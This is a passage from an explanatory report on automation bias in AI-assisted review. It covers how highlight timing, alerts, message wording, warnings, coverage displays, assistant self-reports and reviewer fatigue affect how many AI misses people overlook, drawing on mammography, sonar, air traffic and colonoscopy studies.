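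Reviewers are unreliable at choosing their own setting. The 35 participants who preferred one version of the checker did no better than chance at picking the one that had helped them more, and good spellers chose no better than poor ones. Gadala and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people adjusted a threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time. Meyer and Sheridan argue in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* that such control helps users only if they have the relevant information and can act on it. Reviewers of a long file usually lack that information, so the team responsible for the review should choose the threshold, using measurements from its own reviewers.

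### Running a paired pilot

In a paired pilot, the same reviewers judge the same kind of items with and without highlights, and the organisers already know where the targets are. The organisers first run the AI and sort the targets into those it highlights and those it misses. The difference between reviewers' detection rates with and without highlights is *g* for the first group and *l* for the second.

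Half of the reviewers, chosen at random, should start with highlights and the other half without. If everyone follows the same order, a general change between rounds can look like an effect of the AI, which is the weakness of the fixed order in Taib's study. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a study with the same fixed order. Its researchers thought that remembering the images was unlikely to matter much because readers went through them quickly, but this doesn't rule out the effects of other changes between rounds. The study that Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed shows that randomising the order is feasible even with 50 readers.

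A gap between rounds, such as the six weeks in Taib's study, also helps, but reviewers will remember a 400-page file better than a mammogram. A law firm could prepare two comparable files and have each reviewer read one with highlights and the other without, swapping which file is highlighted for half of the reviewers.

The hardest requirement is to include enough targets that the AI missed. If reviewers judge 14 of them once with highlights and once without, a measured drop of 32 percentage points in the share found has a margin of error of about 35 points. With 100 such targets, the margin shrinks to about 13 points. Both margins treat the two readings as independent, and comparing the same reviewer on the same target usually narrows them. Having more people judge the same 14 targets helps less than adding targets, because those 14 may be unusual.

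If 1% of items are targets and the AI highlights 90% of them, one item in 1,000 is a target the AI missed. A pilot would need about 100,000 items to collect 100 of these misses naturally, so nearly every pilot has to add targets and AI misses from past work. Strigini and colleagues show how to correct the total afterwards. In their example, a reader who misses 23.5% of cancers in a trial where a fifth are difficult would miss 18.9% in a clinic where a tenth are difficult. A team can likewise measure *g* and *l* on a set enriched this way, then calculate the total using the value of *s* from live work.

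The correction fixes the proportions, but reviewers still behave differently on the test set than they would at work. An enriched set weakens the low-prevalence effect, and frequent AI errors make reviewers trust the AI less, which makes *l* look too small. Both problems are reasons to spread the AI misses thinly over many people. For example, 20 reviewers could each read a different set of 500 items containing 25 targets, five of which the AI misses. That gives 100 AI misses in each condition, at a prevalence of 5% and with an AI that highlights 80% of the targets. This design is much closer to live work than a test set in which two-thirds of the women have cancer, though it still isn't realistic. At half a minute an item, each reviewer would need about four hours for each condition.

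Reviewers who know they are taking part in a test tend to be more alert. *Comparison of standard and double reading* argues that this raises sensitivity in unaided reading, so a test can understate how much the software helps.

The pilot's time limits should match those of live work, because nobody can reliably correct for a mismatch later. Aubreville notes that studies disagree on whether time pressure increases automation bias, and that the answer may depend on the task. With unlimited time, reviewers may read unhighlighted pages that they would skip in live work. The limits may have to differ between the two conditions. If a firm plans to allow ten hours for a file with highlights instead of the present thirteen, the pilot should compare ten hours with highlights against thirteen without.

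Reviewers should mark where each target is as well as say that there is one. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues re-examined 5,839 reports on women with cancer and found that about 13.5% of the recalls were for a spot that was not the cancer, whether or not the readers had used the software. Counting those as finds would make both *g* and *l* less accurate, because a false highlight elsewhere in the image can lead to a recall that is right only by luck. The organisers should also record false alarms and reading time, and break down the AI misses by type and seriousness.

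A team can measure the remaining number, *s*, without reviewers. With 200 known targets typical of the live work, it can estimate an AI sensitivity of 90% to within about four points. In the editorial on Taib's study, which Hall quotes, Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of images representative of its own patients. After a software update, a team can put the new *s* into the formula without repeating the whole pilot, if reviewers still use the highlights the same way. Strigini and colleagues warn that they may not, because people can become more complacent with experience or better at spotting the AI's failures. A team that ran its pilot with newcomers may therefore need to repeat it once those reviewers have worked with the highlights for some months.

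## Choosing how highlights are shown and what the AI says it did not check

Reviewers using the same AI may overlook more or fewer of the targets it misses, depending on when the highlights appear, what form they take and what the reviewers know about gaps in its coverage. A team that buys an AI usually can't change what it detects, but can often change these factors.

### When the highlights appear

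Showing highlights from the start saves the most time, because reviewers can go straight to the marked places. If reviewers instead search and record an answer before seeing the highlights, the highlights can't draw their attention during that search or make the rest of the page look clear.

In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, the psychologist Melina Kunar compared showing red boxes around suspected tumours from the start with showing them only after people had searched the mammogram. Twenty people without medical training judged 1,000 mammograms in each order, 100 of which contained a tumour. A box marked the tumour correctly in 60 of these, was in the wrong place in 20, and was missing in the other 20. People missed 29% of the tumours when they saw the boxes from the start. When they searched first, they missed 21% and raised no more false alarms.

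The gain came mainly from the tumours with a misplaced box. For tumours with no box, the difference between the two orders could be due to chance. The experiment therefore supports searching first where a false highlight might distract from a real target in the same image, but gives little support for it where the AI has marked nothing.

People who searched first missed 11% of the correctly boxed tumours, compared with 6% when the boxes were there from the start. Kunar suggests that they were defending an answer they had already given. These extra misses would matter more with a better AI. If the 21% and 29% are averages over all the tumours, people missed about 36% of the tumours without a correct box when they searched first and about 64% when they didn't. At those rates, searching first reduces the total number of misses only if the AI correctly boxes fewer than about 85% of tumours (or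 about 74%, if the averages instead give equal weight to the three kinds of tumour image). With an AI that correctly boxes 90%, people who searched first would miss two or three more tumours in every 100, assuming that they used the boxes in the same way.

Du-Crow and colleagues object that people who know marks will follow search differently than they would alone. Kunar reports their eye-tracking evidence that such readers covered less of the image before the marks appeared than readers without software did, perhaps because they treated the software as a safety net. Kunar answers that searching first still led to fewer misses. But the experiment compared searching first only with seeing boxes from the start, and the objection is about how it compares with never having boxes.

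Another option is to show highlights only when reviewers ask for them. Kunar tried this with 20 people and excluded one from the analysis. Reviewers asked for highlights on only 34% of the images, and about equally often whether or not there was a tumour. They missed 32% of the tumours, compared with 26% when highlights were shown from the start, but their false alarms fell from 30% to 17%.

Radiologists have done better with a different kind of request, in which they ask the software about a specific spot. In an experiment by Hupse and colleagues, 12 readers clicked on a spot that worried them, and the software showed its mark and suspicion score only for that spot. The readers scored 0.62 with this system and 0.57 unaided on a measure that counts only findings in the correct location, at low false-alarm rates. Ordinary marks, which appeared after the readers had recorded their findings,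 did not change the score. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (2010) also reports that interactive use raised sensitivity from 25.1% to 34.8% at false-positive rates below 10%, while the average reading time stayed at about 85 seconds.

Software that responds only to the reader's own clicks can't draw attention away from the rest of the image, but it also can't point out a tumour the reader never noticed. It suits reviewers who often see a target and wrongly dismiss it, as many of Taib's readers probably did. A reviewer who has correctly found a target could still drop it if the AI gives it a low score. About 40% of the examinations in Hupse's study contained cancer, so the study's result may not carry over to ordinary screening, where cancer is much less common and readers may rarely click.

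### An alert after the reviewer says "clear"

German screening centres have used an AI viewer that lets radiologists search first and interrupts them only when the AI disagrees. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, where two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. The radiologists could choose this viewer for any examination. If a radiologist using it judged an examination clear but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the viewer showed an alert and the suspicious area. The radiologist then had to accept or reject the suggestion.

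At least one radiologist used the AI viewer for 260,739 of the women. Alerts appeared for 2,233 of them, and radiologists accepted 1,077. Of the women with accepted alerts, 204 had cancer, although the other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that the centres found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women with the AI. The study was not randomised, and the research team included people from Vara, which makes the AI.

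The viewer also put a "normal" tag on the examinations the AI found least suspicious before anyone read them, which could lead radiologists to search them less. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Some of that difference is sensible, because the tagged examinations were much less likely to contain cancer.

The published counts allow a rough check on whether radiologists missed more cancers because of the tag. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged examinations, or 12.9 per 100,000. In the control group, where radiologists saw no tags, they found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations the AI would have tagged, or 23.3 per 100,000. At that rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found 36 cancers among the tagged examinations instead of 20.

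Chance could explain this difference, and so could the radiologists' choices about when to use the AI. If the tag did cause it, the tag led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers, while the system as a whole is estimated to have helped them find about 260 more. The system would still be well worth having, but a designer could keep the alerts and drop the tag. Radiologists would then read more than half the examinations more slowly. Nobody in the study used the alerts without the tag, so it can't show how many more cancers they would find that way.

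Reviewers who search a full 400-page file before seeing the highlights lose most of the time that highlights save. A reviewer who takes thirteen hours to read the file and then an hour to check 30 highlights spends more time than one working without AI. The extra time makes sense when a missed email could decide a lawsuit. But when a firm buys an AI to cut reading time, its reviewers will need the highlights from the start, and the firm will need another way to guard against what the AI misses.

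### A box on the image or a message beside it

People might rely on the AI less if it shows a short message beside the image instead of a box, which attracts the eye and can cover part of the image. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested this with 152 people recruited through a university. Each judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a tumour. The message correctly warned of 20 tumours and missed 10. It also gave a false warning on 90 of the 270 clear images.

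Four groups saw different wording. Two saw a message only when the AI suspected cancer, and the other two saw one on every image.

| Message when the AI suspected cancer | Message on the other images | Participants | Share of "present" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cancer Present" | None | 39 | 67.6% |
| "Cancer Likely" | None | 39 | 61.0% |
| "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" | 38 | 64.6% |
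| "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" | 36 | 61.6% |

People still relied too much on the AI when it showed no boxes. Overall, they missed more tumours when the AI had given no warning than when it had given one, and false warnings led to more false alarms. The gap in misses was wider when every image carried a message. A missing warning already suggests that an image is clear, and the words "Cancer Absent" make that explicit.

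The group that saw "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the rest missed the fewest tumours. False alarms were similar in all four groups, and the differences in the last column of the table could be due to chance. Patterson and Kunar recommend testing this version in clinics.

The less certain wording, "Cancer Likely", narrowed the gap in miss rates between tumours with and without a warning, but such a gap can narrow because people do worse when the AI is right. In the group that saw "Cancer Likely" on suspicious images only, people missed more of the tumours with a warning than of those without one. The researchers could not explain this, and it did not happen in the other group with uncertain wording. A team comparing displays should therefore count total misses instead of choosing the display with the smallest gap.

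The experiment shows that people still over-rely on the AI without a box. It had no group with boxes and no group working unaided, so it can't show whether a message causes fewer misses than a box. A message also doesn't show people where to look, which may encourage them to search the whole image. In a long document, though, this would lose much of the time saved, because a lawyer told only that a 60-page contract contains a relevant clause still has 60 pages to read.

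Designers who keep the boxes should also consider their size. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* describes a study of 315 cancer cases and 861 normal ones, in which readers were more likely to recall normal cases when the prompts were larger. The larger prompts may have marked more conspicuous features. But if size itself has an effect, a large box around a harmless spot will lead to more unnecessary recalls than a small one.

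### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

A warning is very easy to add, but it has to change how people search as well as what they think of the AI. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson ran three experiments, each with 40 people who had no medical training. In each experiment, half the participants read a message about the benefits of the boxes and half read a warning.

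The first warning was mild. It stated that the boxes were "likely to cause you to miss a cancer" if used incorrectly. People who read it made about as many errors as those told that the boxes were very helpful.

The second experiment used a much stronger warning. One group read that people rely on the boxes and fail to search properly, and that the boxes are often wrong. The warning ended, "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them." The other group read that the boxes were accurate and that they should use them. Half of the images contained a tumour.

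| Type of error | Strong warning, tumour in 50% of images | Strong warning, tumour in 10% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a tumour when the box was elsewhere | Fewer (effect size 0.69) | No reliable change |
| Missing a tumour when there was no box | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| False alarm on a clear image with a box | Fewer (effect size 0.72) | Fewer (effect size 0.96) |

An effect size of 0.69 means the two groups' averages differed by 69% of the typical spread between people. These are fairly large effects, though the evidence for the two in the 50% column is weak. The warning did not make people miss more of the correctly boxed tumours.

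When tumours were rarer, as they are in most real searches, the warning reduced only false alarms. It made people more sceptical of highlights, but even when tumours were common, it did not noticeably help them find tumours in images without a box. Response times in the second experiment fit this, because people who read the warning took an average of 1.6 seconds an image, slightly less than the 1.7 seconds of those who read about the benefits.

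The comparison may also overstate how much the warning helped. No group received neutral instructions, so some of the difference could come from the praise that the other group read. A vendor's sales presentation might do similar harm, and Kunar and Watson argue that health staff should hear about the drawbacks of such software as well as its benefits.

Telling people to ignore the AI also makes little sense if their team has paid for it. A warning about errors did make people open more detail pages in the job-candidate experiment described earlier. But those participants had specific pages to open, while such a warning gives someone searching an unmarked mammogram only a general reason to be careful. A warning that the AI can't read handwriting would be more useful to a lawyer than a warning that it sometimes makes mistakes, because the lawyer would then know which pages to read.

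### Keeping the unhighlighted text readable

A summary hides whatever the AI leaves out. Highlighting keeps everything visible but divides the text into marked and unmarked parts. *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents* (Gu, Arawjo and colleagues, 2024) describes a method between the two, which prints less important words in lighter shades of grey.

A language model shortens each sentence in rounds, deleting more words each time. The page still shows every word of the original, with the words the model deletes first in the lightest grey and the words it never deletes in black. The software checks that each shortened version is still grammatical, so a reader can read the black words alone as complete sentences.

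In the main test, 18 people read three passages from a graduate admissions test, each about 450 words long with four questions. They read one with this technique, one as plain text and one in which the software dimmed the most common words.

| Display | Average time | Score compared with plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Dimming by repeated shortening | 8.1 minutes | Higher |
| Plain text | 9.3 minutes | – |
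| Dimming of common words | 9.5 minutes | Lower |

Both dimmed versions had about the same share of words in grey, so the difference came from which words were grey. A poor choice left people worse off than plain text did, even though nothing was missing from the page.

Gu and colleagues call an interface "AI-resilient" if it helps people notice an AI's possible errors, judge whether they are errors and recover from those that are. They argue that dimming meets this standard because readers can see each choice the AI made and judge it in its original context. One participant did notice that words linking one idea to the next had turned grey, and objected to it.

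This is a good standard for highlights too, but reviewers may still miss an error they are able to notice. Several participants liked the technique because they could skip the grey words. Suppose an email reads, "The company, which had received two complaints in March, tested the brakes in June." Keeping only the main point would leave "The company tested the brakes in June" and put the complaints in grey. A lawyer trying to prove that the company knew about a defect would need the grey words as evidence.

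The participants also had questions to answer, which gave them a reason to return to the grey text. Many said they read the black words first and went back for details when they needed them. Someone looking for an unexpected sentence has no question to prompt them to go back. The study measured comprehension of short passages, so it can't show how many rare targets people would miss in grey text.

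Dimming worked less well in another reading tool, Scim, which highlights passages in scientific papers. When Fok and colleagues tested early versions of their tool, dimmed text tended to distract people and took more effort to read. People also felt uneasy when long passages had no highlights where they expected something important. In response, the designers aimed for about one highlight per paragraph and let readers ask for more.

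Spreading highlights evenly suits someone who wants the gist of a paper, but it could harm a search for rare targets. A lawyer's unease about ten unmarked pages in the middle of a key report is a good reason to read them. Highlighting something in every paragraph would remove the unease without making the AI better at finding evidence. Letting the reviewer request more highlights is safer, because it lowers the threshold for highlighting only where the reviewer already suspects something is missing.

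### Showing what nobody has viewed

People are bad at remembering where they have looked, so a display could keep track for them. A document viewer could colour the scroll bar beside pages the reviewer has not opened, and a video player could shade the minutes nobody has watched. The reviewer would then know about these gaps before signing off.

Such a display cannot show whether reviewers paid attention to what they opened. Most of the students misled in the space-capsule experiment had opened every reading they needed. Reviewers might also scroll through pages just to clear the colour. Even eye tracking may not solve the problem within a single image, according to *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*. A coverage display is best suited to revealing large gaps, such as an attachment nobody opened or an hour of footage nobody played.

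### Requiring a step before a decision

Software can also require a reviewer to complete a step before closing a case, such as recording an answer before the highlights appear. Romeo and Conti conclude that engaging users is the most promising way to reduce automation bias, and that putting more effort into checking has made people less complacent about wrong recommendations.

But to protect against AI misses, a designer should require the extra effort for passing unhighlighted material, not for disagreeing with the AI. Beck's participants accepted more wrong values when they had to type a correction for each one they rejected. A similar rule in highlighted review, such as requiring a written reason for every dismissed highlight, would make it easier to agree with the AI than to disagree. A reviewer might instead have to confirm that they have read the attachments before marking a file as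 clear.

The German alert was well targeted and added little reading time overall, because fewer than 1% of the women's examinations triggered an alert that a radiologist saw. Radiologists took a median of 99 seconds on examinations with an alert, 69 seconds more than on those with neither an alert nor a tag. If that difference is typical, the 2,233 alerts took about 43 extra hours, or about 13 minutes for each of the 204 cancers. A step that interrupts every case takes far more time and soon becomes a habit that people complete without thinking.

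This kind of alert works only for targets the AI has found. It indirectly helps readers catch targets the AI missed, by letting them search before the AI influences them.

### Why explanations and confidence scores often fail to help

An explanation of why the AI highlighted something, or a score showing its confidence, could help a reviewer reject a false highlight. Romeo and Conti found that explanations can make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to improve their decisions or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical, too demanding or even too simple can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

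Explanations have a more basic problem when the AI misses something, because there is no highlight to explain. Good explanations of the 30 highlighted passages won't help a lawyer find the sentence the AI missed on page 212. They may even do harm if they convince the lawyer that the AI understands the case.

Confidence scores have a mixed record. In Vasconcelos's study, highlighting the code an AI was least sure about did not help programmers, and in Taib's, low scores may have reassured readers about women they would otherwise have recalled. But Patterson and Kunar cite a 2017 paper by Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe reporting that graded marks can be more effective than on-or-off marks. A faint mark can show a passage that would otherwise fall just below the threshold, though grading can't help with a target the AI scores near zero.

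### What an AI assistant says about its own search

Many reviewers now ask an AI assistant to search a folder and report back in words. A report such as "I found 30 relevant passages" leaves out what the reviewer most needs to know about the rest of the folder. Gu and colleagues compare omissions from a summary to emails that a spam filter wrongly removes, which nobody can discover by looking at the inbox.

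A useful report lists the files, pages or minutes the assistant searched, those it could not open or read, and the kinds of target it did not look for. Suppose an assistant searches the 400-page file but can't read 28 scanned pages. It highlights 30 pages and leaves 342 searched pages unhighlighted. As in the earlier example, one page in 100 contains a target, but only about one in 890 of the pages the AI searched but did not highlight does.

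| | Pages | Reading time | Targets expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not searched by the AI | 28 | 56 minutes | 0.28 |
| Searched but unhighlighted | 342 | 11.4 hours | 0.38 |

An hour on the 28 unread pages is about nine times as productive as an hour on the other unmarked pages. Without the list, all 370 pages look the same, and the reviewer may assume the AI has checked them all.

An assistant may not mention files it could not open unless someone asks, so a team should request a list of them. The team can test this by adding a damaged file to the folder and seeing whether the assistant mentions it. Where possible, the list should come from the software's record of which files it opened and how many pages it read, rather than from the assistant's account. Even a file count helps. If the folder contains 212 files and the record shows 205, someone needs to find out what happened to the other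 seven.

Even if a file opened, it may contain material the assistant could not interpret, such as handwriting, a chart or a conversation in a noisy recording. The assistant may also have searched for the wrong thing. If the lawyer asked for emails about a "defect", the report should make clear whether the search covered complaints that never used that word, so that the lawyer can widen the request before reading anything.

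These statements help only if reviewers act on them. Kunar and Watson's strong warning did not help people find tumours in images without a box, which gives reason to doubt that a general disclaimer at the end of a report would help much. A list of 28 page numbers is more promising because it gives the reviewer a small, definite task. A firm could test this in its paired pilot by giving the list to half of the reviewers and counting how many open those pages and how many targets they find there.

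The statement "I searched all 400 pages and found nothing else" may reassure a lawyer the way "Cancer Absent" seems to have reassured Patterson and Kunar's participants. It can be true even if the AI missed the sentence on page 212. It would be safer for the assistant to say that it searched all 400 pages and give the share of known targets it found in the firm's own tests.

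## Whether tired reviewers rely more on highlights, and how to schedule the work

People do much of their review work late in the day, near the end of a long session or at night, and a display that suits an alert reviewer may suit a tired one less well. The experiments so far don't support a simple claim that tired reviewers rely more on the AI, as many people assume, or that they rely less, though there are good reasons to expect either.

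### Why tired people might check less, or more

Tired reviewers may check less because tired people save effort. Engle-Friedman, Mathew and colleagues (2018), in *The role of sleep deprivation and fatigue*, kept 20 students awake all night, let 19 others sleep at home, and gave both groups small tasks in the morning. One task was a reading passage with four questions and an instruction to answer only the last. Of the students kept awake, 90% skipped the instructions and answered all four, compared with 58% of those who had slept. The students kept awake also expected to need an average of 129 minutes to read an article, compared with 77 for the others. A reviewer who similarly expects 370 unmarked pages to take a long time will be tempted to trust the AI and skip them.

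The compensatory control model, published by the psychologist Robert Hockey in 1997, predicts the opposite. In this model, people under stress or fatigue protect the goals that matter most to them by trying harder, and let less important ones slip. A reviewer who knows they are tired and worries about making a mistake may therefore check the AI more carefully than usual and fall behind on something else.

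The model doesn't establish whether tired reviewers rely more on highlights, because tired people can also cope by lowering their standards. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, drew on the same line of research to predict that tired operators would rely on automation more. Much depends on how reviewers see their job, since they are likely to protect what they consider the main task when tired. Those who think their job is to judge 30 highlights, rather than search the whole file, are therefore likely to neglect the other pages. Highlights probably encourage this narrower view, since reviewers have to make a decision about each highlight but not about each unmarked page. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* describes a similar risk for tired pilots, who may keep up their main task by paying less attention to everything around it.

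People also have to notice that they are tired before they can compensate. *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* (Kayser, Puig and Estepp, 2022) describes an experiment in which people were limited to four or six hours of sleep a night. Participants felt sleepier at first, then reported little further change, although their performance kept falling. After a week of short nights, a reviewer may feel well enough to see no need for extra care.

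Tired reviewers probably miss more targets even without an AI, so a rise in misses doesn't prove that they rely on it more. In Taib's study, highlights lowered the median reader's sensitivity to cancers the AI missed from 71% to 39%. Suppose tired readers found 50% of these cancers unaided and 35% with highlights. They would miss more in both conditions, but highlights would lower their sensitivity by 15 percentage points instead of 32, so fatigue would have made them less dependent on the AI. To measure how fatigue affects reliance, researchers need to test people both rested and tired, with and without highlights, and report results separately for targets the AI missed. None of the studies below does all of this.

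### A night without sleep

In 2011, the Berlin laboratory behind the space-capsule experiments published a direct test of whether people check an aid less after a night without sleep. Thirty-two engineering students ran the simulated life-support system in two sessions a week apart. One session began at 10 a.m. and the other at 4 a.m., when the students had been awake for at least 20 hours. An automated aid diagnosed faults during three of the five 40-minute blocks, and the students could check each diagnosis by opening readings.

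The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in each session, and also a wrong one near the end of the second session. Half of the students faced the wrong diagnosis during the day and half at night.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Average time before ordering a repair | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Share of the necessary readings opened | 92% | 97% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

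These students did not rely on the aid more when they were short of sleep. Their reactions in a simple test were about 5% slower at night, so slower thinking may account for some of the extra time, but it can't explain why they opened more of the readings. The difference in errors is large, but different students faced the wrong diagnosis by day and at night, and if one more had followed it at night, chance could have explained the difference.

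The extra care had drawbacks for the students, who also had to click an icon whenever it appeared, to confirm a communication link. At night, their responses to the icon became slower as the session went on, and they rated their workload higher than by day. Half of the students had an aid that could also carry out the repairs. When they had to work without it in the last block, they had more trouble at night than by day.

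It is hard to say how far this applies to searching. An alarm told the students when something was wrong, and they knew which few readings to open, whereas an AI miss triggers no alarm and could be anywhere. The wrong diagnosis also led to a commission error, so the experiment is better evidence about false highlights than about AI misses. The researchers suggest that people may check more only when their workload is fairly low, because checking helps them stay awake. The finding may therefore not apply to a lawyer with 370 unmarked pages and a deadline.

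It is also unclear whether sleep loss generally makes people more careful. The Berlin researchers cite two studies in which people took fewer risks after up to 36 hours awake, but Kayser and colleagues list risk-taking among the effects of sleep deprivation.

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) tested sleep loss in a real search task. The participants were 36 active-duty military personnel trained to find threats on the sea floor. In each session, they scrolled through sonar scans containing five targets of the main type and five of other types. An automatic system circled objects that might be main targets. It missed some targets and circled some harmless objects, at rates the researchers kept secret for security reasons. The participants accepted or rejected each circle and also marked targets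 they found themselves.

Everyone searched at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day, without sleeping in between. One of the first two sessions had no circles, and the other three had them.

| | Alert, no circles | Alert, with circles | 12:30 a.m., with circles | 7 a.m. next day, with circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets found | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| False circles accepted | – | 27% | 21% | 23% |
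| Correct circles rejected | – | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| Average time | 89 minutes | 103 minutes | 84 minutes | 73 minutes |
| Trust in the system (1 to 7) | – | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

The participants did not accept more false circles as the night went on, and they trusted the system less. But they got worse at judging their own work. By the last session they were more confident in their false alarms than they had been when alert, while their confidence in correct finds had not changed.

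The steady detection rate doesn't show that the circles protected people from fatigue, because nobody searched without them when tired. Smith and colleagues doubt that the circles kept the rate steady. In an earlier study of theirs, trained personnel also kept up their performance through a sleepless night without circles.

Practice also complicates the results, because the participants gained experience as they lost sleep. People searching without circles took an average of 105 minutes at 7 a.m., while others doing the same at 6 p.m., in their second session, took 73. Participants were no less alert in the evening, so practice alone could explain the 30-minute drop in the sessions with circles. Practice could also have hidden some of the harm from fatigue.

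For AI misses, the paper's main gap is that it doesn't report separately how many uncircled targets people found. Its measure of over-reliance covers only the false circles they accepted. The total could stay steady even if people found fewer uncircled targets. Suppose, as a guess, that the system circled four in five of the main targets, and that every correct circle a participant accepted counted as a find. The published averages would then imply that participants found about 84% of the uncircled targets when alert and 69% at the end of the night. With only one such target per person in each session, a drop of this size could easily be chance, but the study can't rule out that tired people searched less outside the circles.

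### The early morning without a sleepless night

In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the body clock from that of sleep loss. Their participants came to the laboratory at 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. Nobody had to stay up all night, though some may have slept less than usual before the early session.

Forty-nine of them used the space-capsule simulation. Those who came at 5 a.m. inspected the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often before a fault occurred. They also took more steps to check the aid's first wrong diagnosis than they had taken for a correct one, while the 5 p.m. group did not. The extra checking did not make them reliably more accurate, whereas in the Berlin experiment the people who checked more avoided the error. Across both groups, only 17% of the repairs people ordered for the wrongly diagnosed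 fault were correct.

In a second test, 47 participants did several jobs at once, including watching for a red light to come on. They noticed it 85% of the time at 5 p.m. but 64% at 5 a.m. The drop appeared only when another job, keeping a moving target in position, was difficult. They did their other main jobs about equally well at both times.

People generally find watching for the light boring and give it the lowest priority. A reviewer with 30 highlights to judge may feel the same way about searching the unhighlighted pages. If so, a reviewer at 5 a.m. could examine the highlights carefully and still miss more on the other pages.

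### Hours at the same task

Wohleber et al. studied fatigue from time on task. For two hours, 131 students each supervised four simulated drones. In the harder of two image tasks, software put red boxes around tanks it identified as enemies, and the students checked its work before approving or refusing a strike. The software sometimes boxed friendly tanks or failed to box enemy ones. Its recommendations were right 87% of the time for half of the students and 60% of the time for the rest.

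Students agreed with the software less over the two hours, especially those with the less reliable version, although the researchers had expected agreement to rise as students tired. But the students with the less reliable version did not become more accurate. Their accuracy stayed about the same for the first 45 minutes, fell over the next hour, and recovered in the last 15 minutes, when they knew the session was nearly over. After 45 minutes, students with either version also let more images expire without opening them.

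Agreeing less with an AI is therefore not the same as checking it more. Wohleber et al. suggest that judging the software's advice had become one more chore, and that tired students dropped it. By the end, they were agreeing with the software less often than its accuracy justified. The results combine misplaced and missing boxes, so they can't show whether the students overlooked more of the unboxed tanks. (*The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance* is an earlier paper on the same 131 people, so it is not independent support.)

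The closest evidence on fatigue and AI misses comes from simulated air traffic control. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) gave 102 students a display that highlighted pairs of aircraft flying towards each other's paths at the same altitude. The students had to work out which pairs would come too close and change the altitude of one aircraft in each. The software failed to highlight six of the 30 pairs that would have come too close. Every three minutes, the students rated their fatigue and workload from 1 to 10.

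When a student's fatigue was one point above their own average, their odds of resolving an unhighlighted conflict fell by a factor of 1.71. A student who normally resolves 70% of these conflicts would then resolve about 58%. Workload mattered at least as much, with the odds falling by a factor of 2.02 for each point. The two ratings tended to rise together, and the researchers analysed them separately, so some of the apparent effect of fatigue may come from workload.

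Another 102 students used software that resolved conflicts automatically. Their fatigue did not predict how many of the software's misses they caught, but the data don't establish that the two groups differed in this respect. The analysis also included no unaided work, so fatigue might have increased misses just as much without highlights. The finding is still useful for planning a review, because it suggests that tired reviewers are more likely to miss the targets that the AI misses.

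### Over a day of colonoscopies

Hospital schedules mix several kinds of fatigue. A doctor doing a sixth colonoscopy has spent longer on the task than one doing a first, but it is also later in the day and the doctor may be running behind. *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies which found that radiologists overlooked more and raised more false alarms later in the day.

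Lu and colleagues combined two randomised trials from Wuhan, covering 1,780 colonoscopies, and compared procedures in the first part of a morning or afternoon with those in the last two hours. Some doctors worked without AI, some had boxes around suspected polyps, some had a monitor that tracked how fast they withdrew the camera, and some had both. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* (Huang, Michal and colleagues, 2026) used 1,700 procedures from a Montreal hospital to compare doctors' first three colonoscopies of the day with their fourth to seventh.

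| | Doctor found an adenoma, earlier | Doctor found an adenoma, later |
|---|---|---|
| Wuhan, no AI | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Wuhan, boxes | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Wuhan, speed monitor | 19.5% | 20.0% |
| Wuhan, boxes and speed monitor | 27.8% | 35.4% |
| Montreal, no AI | 39.4% | 40.9% |
| Montreal, boxes | 49.9% | 39.9% |

Across all the AI groups, the Wuhan doctors found an adenoma in 23% of earlier colonoscopies and 22% of later ones. Lu and colleagues conclude that AI could overcome the decline seen without it. The paper's summary box says that detection without AI was higher in late sessions, but its results show the reverse. The combined AI rate held steady because of the groups with the speed monitor. With boxes alone, detection fell by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.0 without AI, though chance could explain the drop with boxes. Late in a session, doctors with boxes still found more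 than doctors without AI, but the comparison is rough because only one of the two trials tested boxes.

In Montreal, the benefit of the boxes disappeared later in the day. Huang and colleagues suggest alert fatigue, in which doctors respond less to prompts after seeing many of them. That would mean relying on the AI less, not more. But they inferred this from detection rates and did not measure how doctors responded to the boxes. Doctors might instead have inspected the intestine less carefully because the AI was running, which could also cancel out its benefit. The boxes' advantage shrank by 11.5 percentage points, give or take about 12 judging by the published margins of error, so chance could just about explain the drop.

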